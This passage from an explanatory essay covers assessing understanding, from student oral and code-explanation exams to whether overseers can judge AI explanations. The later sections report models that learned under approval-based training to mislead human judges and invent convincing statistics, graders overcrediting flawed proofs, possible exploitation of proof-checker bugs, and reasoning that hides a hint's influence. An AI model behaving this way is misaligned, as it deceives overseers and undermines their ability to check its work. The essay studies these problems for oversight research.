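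Sorting the problems by appearance puts the two polls together and the two parcels together. Sorting them by principle pairs the poll of random voters with the jumpy scale, because chance errors cancel in both. It also pairs the poll of newspaper readers with the scale that reads heavy, because repetition doesn't remove a constant error.

The first experiment had only 16 participants, and the two groups differed in years of practice as well as in how they sorted. It shows what experienced people notice, but not that everyone who sorts by principle can solve the problems. Students can also learn to sort by cue words, such as "how fast" for energy and "tension" for forces. An examiner can write problems in which those cues mislead, for instance by asking how fast a box is moving after a steady push of three seconds, which is a problem for Newton's second law.

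The parcels would also work as a transfer question, which requires students to apply a known idea to a case they haven't met before. Questions of this kind separated the two types of learner in the experiment with the Martian organism, who had done equally well on familiar material. But a wrong answer to a transfer question is weaker evidence than a right one. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army among several roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 30% found it unaided, but about 75% did after a hint that the story might help.

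Many of those people therefore had the idea they needed but didn't think to use it. An examiner can find this out by offering a hint after a student fails a transfer question and recording that the student needed it. The bigger practical problem is that a transfer question is new only once, because by the following year students can find it in the past papers.

### Explaining one's own work

A question about a student's own submission is new for every student. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked such questions in an online programming course in Finland. One exercise was to print a countdown from 5 to 0 for each of three rockets, with "Lift off!" after each countdown. The program needed a loop for the rockets and, inside it, a loop for the numbers. After submitting it, students had to say in a few words what each loop did.

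Of the 65 students whose programs passed all the automatic tests, 13 gave a wrong or irrelevant answer about the outer loop and 15 about the inner one. Several said that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", but then the message would have appeared after every number. In this exercise and an earlier one, about a third of the students got at least one question wrong.

*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) notes that nobody knows why students struggle to interpret their own programs. The course ran in 2020, so chatbots weren't the cause, but students may have copied code from a forum or changed their own until the tests passed. Some may not have tried to answer the questions, because the course accepted any answer and gave almost no credit for them. Students with more programming experience also did better.

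These results are a problem for teachers who use such questions to find out who wrote the code. *Editrail* (2026) quotes an instructor whose teaching assistants hold short check-ins, and who is confident that students who did their own assignment will answer very easily. This is too optimistic, unless a large share of the Finnish class had copied. A student who can't explain a program probably doesn't understand it, but may still have written it.

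*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed using software to generate questions from each student's code, and language models can now do this for essays too. In *Beyond Static Scoring*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built a system that scores an essay against a rubric, drafts up to three follow-up questions and rescores the essay using the replies. They call the follow-ups essential for measuring understanding, but they have little evidence for this. Nine instructors tried the system on answers they had written themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well it captured a student's understanding at 3.7 with the rubric alone and 3.9 with the follow-ups.

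Better evidence comes from an operating systems course in Israel. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) examined all 247 students on programs they had been allowed to write with AI help. Each student had 16 minutes at a locked-down computer to type answers to three questions from an AI examiner about particular lines of their code. The examiner made the next question harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one. A second AI agent scored the program without access to the exam. A third scored the exam with no direct access to the program, so that good code would not inflate the score for explaining it.

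The automatic tests barely distinguished between students, because the median score was 100 out of 100 on both exercises that had them. The exam scores varied much more. On the exercise for which the whole class took the exam, exam scores had almost no correlation with code quality (−0.07) but a correlation of 0.42 with students' average grades in the rest of their degree. One student whose code looked machine-made explained it well and got 92. Another student couldn't explain a line that stops a loop, denied having written it and asked for a different question, but still got 69.

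Sarne and colleagues didn't have people examine the same students, so it isn't certain that the scores reflect understanding. Average grades may also reflect diligence or skill at exams. Students who typed more got higher scores, though controlling for length only lowered the correlation with grades from about 0.42 to 0.35.

Students can prepare for questions about a program they submitted by studying it the night before or having a chatbot explain it. If they can then answer new questions about the program, they have learned something. Their answers can help an examiner judge whether they understand the program, but not who wrote it.

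### Three questions for the polished answer

Oral exams are coming back because of chatbots. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) reports on American colleges using them, and *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a similar change in Europe. The advantage of an oral exam over a fixed test is that the examiner can base each question on the student's last reply.

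Suppose whoever wrote the polished statistics answer takes one. They wrote that the standard error falls, so the examiner asks what would happen if ten researchers each measured 100 people, and then if each measured 400. Someone who knows what a standard error is will say that the ten averages would be closer together with 400. If the researchers were measuring heights with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, nearly all the averages would be within 2 centimetres of the true average with 100 people and within 1 centimetre with 400. Someone who only knows the phrase may say that the averages would be "more precise", which repeats the original answer.

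The answer also includes the claim that a larger sample becomes more representative. The examiner asks whether that would still be true if the researcher recruited only basketball players. It wouldn't, because 400 basketball players are no more typical of the city than 100. The interval would get narrower around an average height that is much too high. A student who says yes believes that a larger sample removes bias, a mistake that the vague wording of the original answer hid.

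Finally, the examiner describes a second researcher who measured 400 people instead of 100, made no mistakes in the calculation and still got an interval of the same width. How could that happen? The width is

width = 3.92 × standard deviation / √*n*,

so quadrupling the sample would have halved it if nothing else had changed. The spread of heights must therefore have doubled, perhaps because the second researcher included children, or else the researcher wanted to be 99.99% confident instead of 95%. A student who has learned only that larger samples give narrower intervals will insist that somebody made a mistake. This question is the hardest to rehearse, because the student has to reason backwards and bring in something the original answer never mentioned. It is also the one that a nervous student who does understand is most likely to miss.

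An examiner who asks "Do the chance errors cancel out?" learns very little, because the student can just agree. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) found this problem in their own AI examiner, which holds a typed conversation with the student. It was supposed to give full credit only for what students volunteered, and less for their answers to specific questions.

Challen and Zilles tested the system on simulated students, each played by a language model. A model playing a student who knows nothing about a real topic may still reveal knowledge of it, so they invented a topic, the "Korvath Procedure" for judging whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself. They gave each simulated student only the facts it was meant to know. Six of the students were bluffers, including one that confidently made things up and one that tried to get the answers out of the examiner,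 and all six got the lowest grade. But Challen and Zilles had kept revising the system until it behaved as they wanted, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle new tricks.

Challen and Zilles later added a simulated student who knew everything but gave only one fact per question. It should have received the second-highest grade at best, but it received the highest because the examiner's questions had begun to include terms from the model answer. The same leniency had affected real students. In a course of 11 people who could repeat the exams, the system gave its top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model that read the finished transcripts gave it to only two. The original model also graded much more harshly when it reread the transcripts than it had during the live exam, so the problem was grading during the conversation. Challen and Zilles now plan to base grades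 on the whole transcript.

### How far to trust one oral exam

Human examiners are inconsistent too. Challen and Zilles cite research on a British clinical exam for doctors, where differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. When the two of them graded ten of their own transcripts, they agreed exactly on six.

AI graders can agree closely without being right. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, ran spoken final exams for two New York University classes of 36 and 37 students. Three language models graded each transcript separately, then revised their scores after reading each other's assessments. In the first class, all three gave the same score 29% of the time before revising and 74% afterwards. The increase may have come from good evidence in the assessments, but the models may also have moved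 towards a shared mistake. The instructor's grades were closest to the most lenient model's until he read the stricter models' evidence and mostly deferred to them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this check was informal.

Luck with the questions may matter more than the grader. When Sarne and colleagues graded the same transcripts again, the scores hardly changed. But two exams taken by the same student, on different programs, had a correlation of only 0.31. In another course, where staff gave 628 students two five-minute exams each, the correlation was 0.34. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates how reliable the average of *k* exams is if *r* is the correlation between any two:

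reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.31, the average of two exams has a reliability of 0.47, and it would take about nine exams to reach 0.8, a common target. These figures somewhat underestimate the exams' reliability, because students may really have understood one program better than the other. Even so, a single 16-minute exam is a weak basis for a grade.

### Cost and cheating

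Most human examiners could not give nine oral exams per student. *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days* (Linn, 2026) describes a pace of about six a day. The two five-minute exams for 628 students took 21 staff about 180 hours in total, or 17 minutes per student. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two graders paid $25 an hour would cost about $750 for 36 exams of 25 minutes each, or roughly $21 per student.

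AI-run exams cost much less. Typed exams cost about $0.27 each in Challen and Zilles's course and at most $1.37 each in the Israeli course, where a teaching assistant also spent about 40 hours running the system. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a half-hour spoken exam costs about $3.40 once a course has used up the speaking time included in a subscription.

They argue that a rehearsed answer fails within one or two follow-up questions, and that a student who has practised enough to handle any follow-up has learned the material. That seems right if the questions are unpredictable, but their examiner was at first quite predictable. When told to choose one of eight case studies at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have told the others what to prepare. For the second class, they used ordinary code to choose the case, and no case came up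 in more than 22% of exams.

Students in New York took the exam wherever they liked and filmed themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit they couldn't fully prevent a second AI system from feeding a student answers through a headset. The Israeli students used a room with cameras, and the instructor checked about five minutes of each hour of footage.

No one knows how well oral exams catch work that someone else wrote. The Israeli system rated 19 of 461 exams as failing to show that the student wrote the work, but Sarne and colleagues could not check those verdicts. Unlike the Deakin researchers' study of essays, none of these studies deliberately included bought or AI-written work among the submissions, so there are no figures for sensitivity or specificity.

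### Another kind of fluency

Oral exams may also replace one kind of fluency with another. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, objects that many oral marking schemes reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". For the roughly 1% of adults who stammer, a long pause can be a physical block in producing speech, which doesn't show whether they know the answer. Hurst thinks that 25% extra time does little to help, and that excusing these students altogether would deprive them of practice in communicating.

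He proposes that universities stop marking delivery and mark only reasoning, evidence and analysis, unless a programme explicitly assesses public speaking as a professional standard, as in the performing arts. This would make oral exams better tests for everyone, because smooth delivery is a poor sign of understanding. Delivery easily becomes part of the mark. In the New York rubric, for example, one of the five equally weighted scores was for communication, which included how well students structured their answers when the examiner pushed back.

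Changing the criteria doesn't stop a marker from being impressed by a confident speaker. Marking from a transcript would help, because the transcript can leave out pauses. But the exam itself can still penalise students for pausing. The New York system originally treated five seconds of silence as a lost connection and asked "Are you there?" while students were thinking. Ipeirotis and Rizakos raised the limit to 15 seconds, but the interruptions continued, and they plan to raise it to 30.

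Hurst also suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions that students answer in their own time. He believes this would still protect against AI, but that is doubtful because a student with an hour to reply can ask a chatbot. A typed exam in a supervised room, like the Israeli one, avoids this problem and doesn't require speech, but it favours people who type quickly and write easily.

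Practice in speaking also matters in oral exams. In *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, Wright and Ji (2026) respond to the Office for Students' call for more vivas by pointing out that some students arrive at university with years of experience debating ideas and others with hardly any. Leaving polish out of the criteria doesn't fully solve this, since students still have to speak to show what they know. Wright and Ji want universities to teach academic discussion before using it to examine students.

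We don't know how many marks students lose in this way. Hurst gives no figures, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't compare scores between groups of students. In their surveys, 83% of the first class and 63% of the second found the exam more stressful than a written one. One international student knew the material but had trouble putting it into English under pressure. Some students with anxiety, however, found the AI examiner easier than an ordinary exam.

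### Giving the tests to AI models

A tester can question a language model thousands of times and start afresh each time, because the model doesn't tire and retains nothing from earlier exams unless someone shows it the transcript. This makes up for many of the limits of a 16-minute exam. If a model answers 3,000 randomly generated versions of the parcel question without a mistake, its error rate on such questions is very probably below 0.1%, because a model with a 0.1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly.

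The result applies only to questions of that kind. Test designers choose questions that expose human mistakes. The work on keystone questions showed that a model can pass those and still fail a question that no competent student would get wrong. Testers of AI models should therefore include questions that seem too easy to ask. They also need material that wasn't in the models' training data, such as an invented topic or a familiar case with one fact changed.

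In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote programs and then answered questions about them, making errors much like those of novice programmers. But asking a model about its own program doesn't test authorship as it does with a student, because any other copy of the model can read the program and answer just as well.

| Test | What a good result helps rule out | How people can prepare without understanding | Cost | Use with AI models |
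| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misconception questions | Common wrong ideas behind correct calculations | Memorise the published answer key | Slow to write, almost free to mark | Poor if the key is public; the wrong options reflect human mistakes |
| Sorting problems | Recognising problems only by appearance | Learn which words signal which principle | Cheap once someone has written matched problems | Useful if the wording gives no clues |
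| Transfer questions | Having memorised only the cases in the course | Learn past questions and their answers | New questions for every exam | Good if the case is really new; testers can generate thousands of versions |
| Questions on one's own work | Handing in something one can't follow | Memorise a chatbot's explanation of it | Very little if software writes the questions, otherwise a few minutes of staff time | Tests whether the model can read the work, but not who produced it |
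| Oral exam by a person | Memorised answers that fail under follow-up | Rehearse likely questions; get live help if unsupervised | About $21 per student with two graders | Flexible, but too slow to find rare failures |
| Oral exam by an AI system | The same, if its questions don't give the answers away | The same, and draw hints from the examiner | About $0.27 to $3.40, plus staff time | Fast enough for thousands of conversations, but the examiner may share the model's blind spots |

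## Can overseers judge an AI's explanation of an answer they cannot check?

Unlike most examiners, people who ask an AI system to diagnose an illness or find a bug often don't know the answer, and may have only the system's explanation to judge it by. The explanation helps them do this only if people find explanations of right answers more convincing than explanations of wrong ones.

### Longer explanations

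*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Each participant read 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers deliberately included questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

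For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer the higher rating 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so those probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers without reasons least, but the long explanations did not noticeably improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.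 They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One question described a moving cart that hits a stationary cart a third as heavy and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two carts have the same velocity after the collision. In one short, confident explanation, it wrongly said this was because collisions conserve velocity. They conserve momentum, so the joined carts move at three quarters of the first cart's speed. Participants only had to judge the answer, so anyone who believed this explanation did well on the question.

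People were better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when its wording matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when that probability was low. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to correct the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

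More recent experiments point the same way. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of an AI system's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. There were only 25 people in each condition, so small differences between types of explanation may not mean much. The study measures

false trust = accepted answers that are wrong / all accepted answers.

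Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Without explanations, a reader accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 25%. With explanations, the same reader accepts 55 right answers and 35 wrong ones, and false trust rises to 39%. If the system had got 95 right, a reader who accepted every answer would have a false trust of only 5% without catching a single mistake, so low false trust can come from an accurate system rather than a careful reader.

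*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared a language model with human advisers. The model's messages were about four times as long, and people rated it more persuasive and more reliable, though 94% of those who dealt with it correctly identified it as AI. Being right made the clearest difference to how persuasive the human advisers were. A helpful track record made the model, but not the humans, more persuasive. Relying on a track record is reasonable for someone who can't check an argument, but it doesn't help them notice when a usually reliable system is wrong. The experiment can't show how much the extra length mattered, because the model and the human advisers differed in many other ways.

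### Training a model on human approval

Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to convince the participants, but developers often do something close to that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's judgements of a model's answers, build a reward model that imitates those judgements, and train the first model to score well with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder for people to reject in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

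The study used two small models. One answered two-option questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the judges evaluated outputs for 250 questions from before and after the model's training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more when they were right.

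| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were right. On stories with the task-specific reward, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

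After training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their gaps were harder to spot. It also made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and the reader commented that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, and faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote for them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

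Critics later found serious problems with the story experiment. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward model never saw the story, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The answering model saw only the first 482 tokens, which left out the information it needed for more than 85% of the questions. When the critics repeated the training, the answering model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a newer model, gave both the answering model and the reward model the whole story, and let the answering model reason first. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking.

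This is a strong objection to treating the table as a forecast of what ordinary training does. But the critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little and they still saw no reward hacking, so missing text can't be the whole explanation.

The readers did make these mistakes, whatever caused them. A reward model without access to the story represents normal training poorly, but it is in much the same position as an overseer who can't check the answer. When a model is rewarded for such an overseer's approval, it gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

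### Model graders and flawed proofs

A judge model has time to read every line, but such models often missed padding when grading essays, and in rubric training they gave credit for content that wasn't there. Mathematical proofs are a hard test for them because one false step can invalidate pages of fluent and otherwise correct work. A writer can also appeal to authority in a proof by naming a famous theorem without showing that it applies.

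In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. Few of the models scored above 5%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. The researchers then gave a judge model the marking scheme and a correct solution to see whether it could replace the human graders, but it gave flawed proofs far too many marks.

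In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer graders on the same six problems. They took correct solutions and planted subtle errors, such as imprecise notation or a lemma (a helper result) used without justification. They intended each error to lose a particular number of marks out of seven. The resulting 48 proofs were mostly correct and well written, like an essay with one missing reason.

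On the scale used to measure agreement with the experts, 1 means identical marks and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A difference of three marks counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Agreement between the two experts who graded the proofs was 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

| Grader | Agreement, single reading | Average marks too high (+) or low (−) | Agreement, arguing for each mark | Average marks too high (+) or low (−) |
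| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

In a single reading, three of the four models were still too generous, and Kimi K2.5 overmarked by almost a third of the available marks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict, so overmarking is no longer universal. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than these four and may grade better.

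All the graders in the table had a correct solution and a marking scheme, which overseers lack when they can't check an answer. When Ospanov and colleagues removed both, no model's agreement exceeded 0.53. Some small models did better without them, apparently because they couldn't follow the official solution and hallucinated details about it.

Training on flawed proofs made graders less generous, but it didn't always make them much better at finding faults. A small Qwen model given the official solution and marking scheme graded 3.23 marks too high on average before training and 0.27 too high after, and its agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Without the solution and scheme, its agreement rose only from 0.06 to 0.07.

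The table's right-hand columns come from a method called MABGrader. The model first writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these cases is, over and over. A formula decides which mark to look at next by picking the one with the highest

average rating + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the round, *N* is how often the judge has already rated that mark and *c* is a constant. A mark gets another look if its ratings are high or if it has had few of them. This helped three of the models a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did just as well, at 0.66, when it graded each proof 16 times with a good prompt and took the most common mark.

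### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can check a proof in a way that doesn't depend on how well it is written. They write the statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid, so it would reject the polished statistics answer for its missing step.

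On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company formalised many of the proofs in Lean and will formalise more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14.

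When Lean accepts a proof, people no longer need to check the argument, but they still have to check the statement. Suppose a model has to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The correct statement says that for every number *N*, there is a prime *p* larger than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "larger than *N*", the model can answer with 3 and 5 for every *N*. Lean will accept this proof, which is valid but shows only that at least one such pair exists.

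When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Confirming this is much less work than checking the proofs. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. A mathematician can read nine lines closely, but if a statement relies on dozens of new definitions, a mistake in any one of them could change what Lean has checked.

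People also have to notice which results the check covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a case from December in which OpenAI's model found a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and Lean accepted the proof. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The six accompanying papers also include the broader claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which Lean's check of the one doesn't cover.

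Lean itself can have bugs, and some once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false, and he wants them fixed urgently. He saw no sign of this in the 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November. Several AI results had needed retracting by then, but none of them had a Lean proof.

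A valid proof can still be a terrible explanation. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Lean accepted the proof, but a grader who went by presentation would have failed it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It named earlier results without discussing why they applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She had to ask another OpenAI model to collect the main claims about one part of the construction, because they were scattered throughout the paper.

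Moshkovitz spent the following weeks working through the proof with AI help and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In early November she gave a three-hour lecture on it. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives two reasons for believing another AI proof, of a quantum computing conjecture he co-wrote: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone over it and understood it. Lean's acceptance is good evidence that the theorem is true. The experts can also say what the proof depends on and where else its ideas might work, which is closer to what an examiner means by understanding.

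### Debate between models

Few answers in medicine, law or history can be checked with the proof checker Lean. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on such questions. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone picks the winner. Developers can train the models to win.

Suppose one model reports that a survey's confidence interval has halved because the sample is now four times as large. Its opponent replies that the 400 rows are the same 100 people, each copied three times. A judge who knows little statistics can still look for repeated rows. Without an opponent, the first model's explanation would probably not have mentioned the copies.

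Debate can save the judge a lot of work in a long calculation. Suppose two models agree on the first line but disagree on the last, 1,024 steps later. The judge asks both for their result at the halfway point. If the results match, the disagreement begins in the second half. Otherwise, it begins in the first. Ten such questions narrow it down to a single step, which the judge can check directly, regardless of how well either model writes.

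The method depends on the judge being able to check that last step. If two models disagree about whether a historian's source is trustworthy, the dispute may end in a judgement call, which the more persuasive model could win. An honest model may also know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake in a long argument for it. Its opponent can then ask it to name the faulty step, and if it can't, it looks to the judge as if it has lost.

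In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, an experiment in which the judges, like the reward model of Wen and colleagues, could not read the whole story behind each question. The ICLR Blogposts critique points out that Khan's judges had several other sources of information for testing an argument, while the reward model saw only one model's argument and had nothing to test it against. Persuasive arguments led Khan's judges towards the truth but led Wen's readers away from it. The most likely reason seems to be that Khan's judges had an opponent's argument or evidence they could check, but the experiments differ in other ways, so they don't prove this.

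MABGrader uses part of the debate idea by making a model argue for every possible mark before choosing one. It isn't a full debate, because the same model writes and judges all the arguments, and it doesn't write any of them in reply to another. Its gains also depend on comparing each argument with the official solution, and Ospanov and colleagues say it doesn't work without one.

### Criticism from a second model

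Critique requires less of the AI systems than debate does. One model answers, a second lists possible faults, and a person decides which faults are real. A criticism such as "the lemma on line 12 needs *n* to be odd" gives that person something specific to check, whereas a critic could write "the argument lacks rigour" about almost any answer.

Researchers were using models as critics by 2022, but in 2024 Wen and colleagues noted that most work on AI assistance for human evaluators hadn't tested that assistance on subtle, misleading errors. Critics can also invent faults, as some models did when they judged correct definitions of software terms. If developers reward a critic whenever a person accepts its objection, it has the same incentive to be convincing as the model it criticises. Rewarding it only for errors that someone later confirms would remove that incentive, but this only works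 when people are able to confirm the errors.

More rounds of criticism don't always help. To produce flawed proofs in large numbers, Ospanov and colleagues had a model plant errors meant to lose a set number of marks, then criticise and revise its own work. After one round, agreement between the intended marks and experts' marks was 0.58. Allowing up to five rounds, and stopping early after two approvals in a row, raised it to 0.88, but allowing up to nine lowered it to 0.74. Each figure comes from only ten proofs, so the best number of rounds is uncertain. The model was also criticising itself, and a separate critic might notice different things.

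### Explanations for a weaker reader

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that a less capable reader can use. In one version, a strong model writes solutions and a much smaller model judges which are correct. The strong model earns a reward when its solution is correct and the small model accepts it. Some versions also train the strong model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the small model can practice rejecting them.

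*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the small model with a simulation of human readers. The researchers asked people to decide, with the help of an explanation, whether a person or an AI system had written a text. They trained a simulator to predict these decisions, then trained a model to write explanations that led the simulator to the right decision. New participants given these explanations were right 63.8% of the time. With the five other kinds of explanation tested, people were right between 51.2% and 55.2% of the time overall, and never more than 50% of the time on AI-written texts.

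The best of the five alternatives used the same training but with a simulator built from a language model's decisions instead of people's, and it reached only 55.2%. When a language model replaced the human participants and read untrained explanations, it got 76.4% right, while people did little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing. A small model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human reader, and explanations that help it check an answer won't necessarily help people.

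The main difference from Wen's experiment is the reward. A model rewarded for approval benefits from defending a wrong answer well, whereas this model was rewarded only when the simulated reader reached the right decision. But it could earn that reward without giving true reasons. If it had learned to sound insistent about AI-written texts and doubtful about the others, readers would have become more accurate without learning how the texts differ. One could test for this by removing the explanations and checking whether people still do better on new texts.

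This kind of training also requires questions with known answers, so developers have to train the model on questions that people can check and hope that it explains its answers just as honestly when nobody can check them.

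## Do a model's explanations of itself match what happens inside it?

An explanation can lead a reader to the right decision without giving the real reason for the model's answer. Researchers therefore judge explanations on both plausibility, which is how convincing they are to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

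Suppose a judge model gives the polished statistics answer 7 out of 10 and writes that it "links sample size to precision through the standard error". A teacher might write the same, so the explanation is plausible. But if the model would have given a 7 to any answer of about that length containing "standard error", the explanation isn't faithful. A faithful explanation would be "It was about 40 words long and used the right terms", which wouldn't convince anyone that the mark was fair.

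Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component for writing explanations, which developers have trained on explanations that people wrote. The component learns how people justify such decisions, but nothing makes its explanations depend on the part of the system that decides. They warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

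Plausibility and faithfulness may still be correlated. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models whose explanations GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness. But the sample was small, and a correlation between models doesn't help a reader decide which of one model's explanations to believe.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's explanations by setting up a situation in which they know one of the real reasons for its answer, since they can't look those reasons up. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and their stated reasons almost never mentioned the pattern.

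Later experiments tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced it.

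*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, when given cues of this kind, acknowledged their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used several kinds of hint and reported lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

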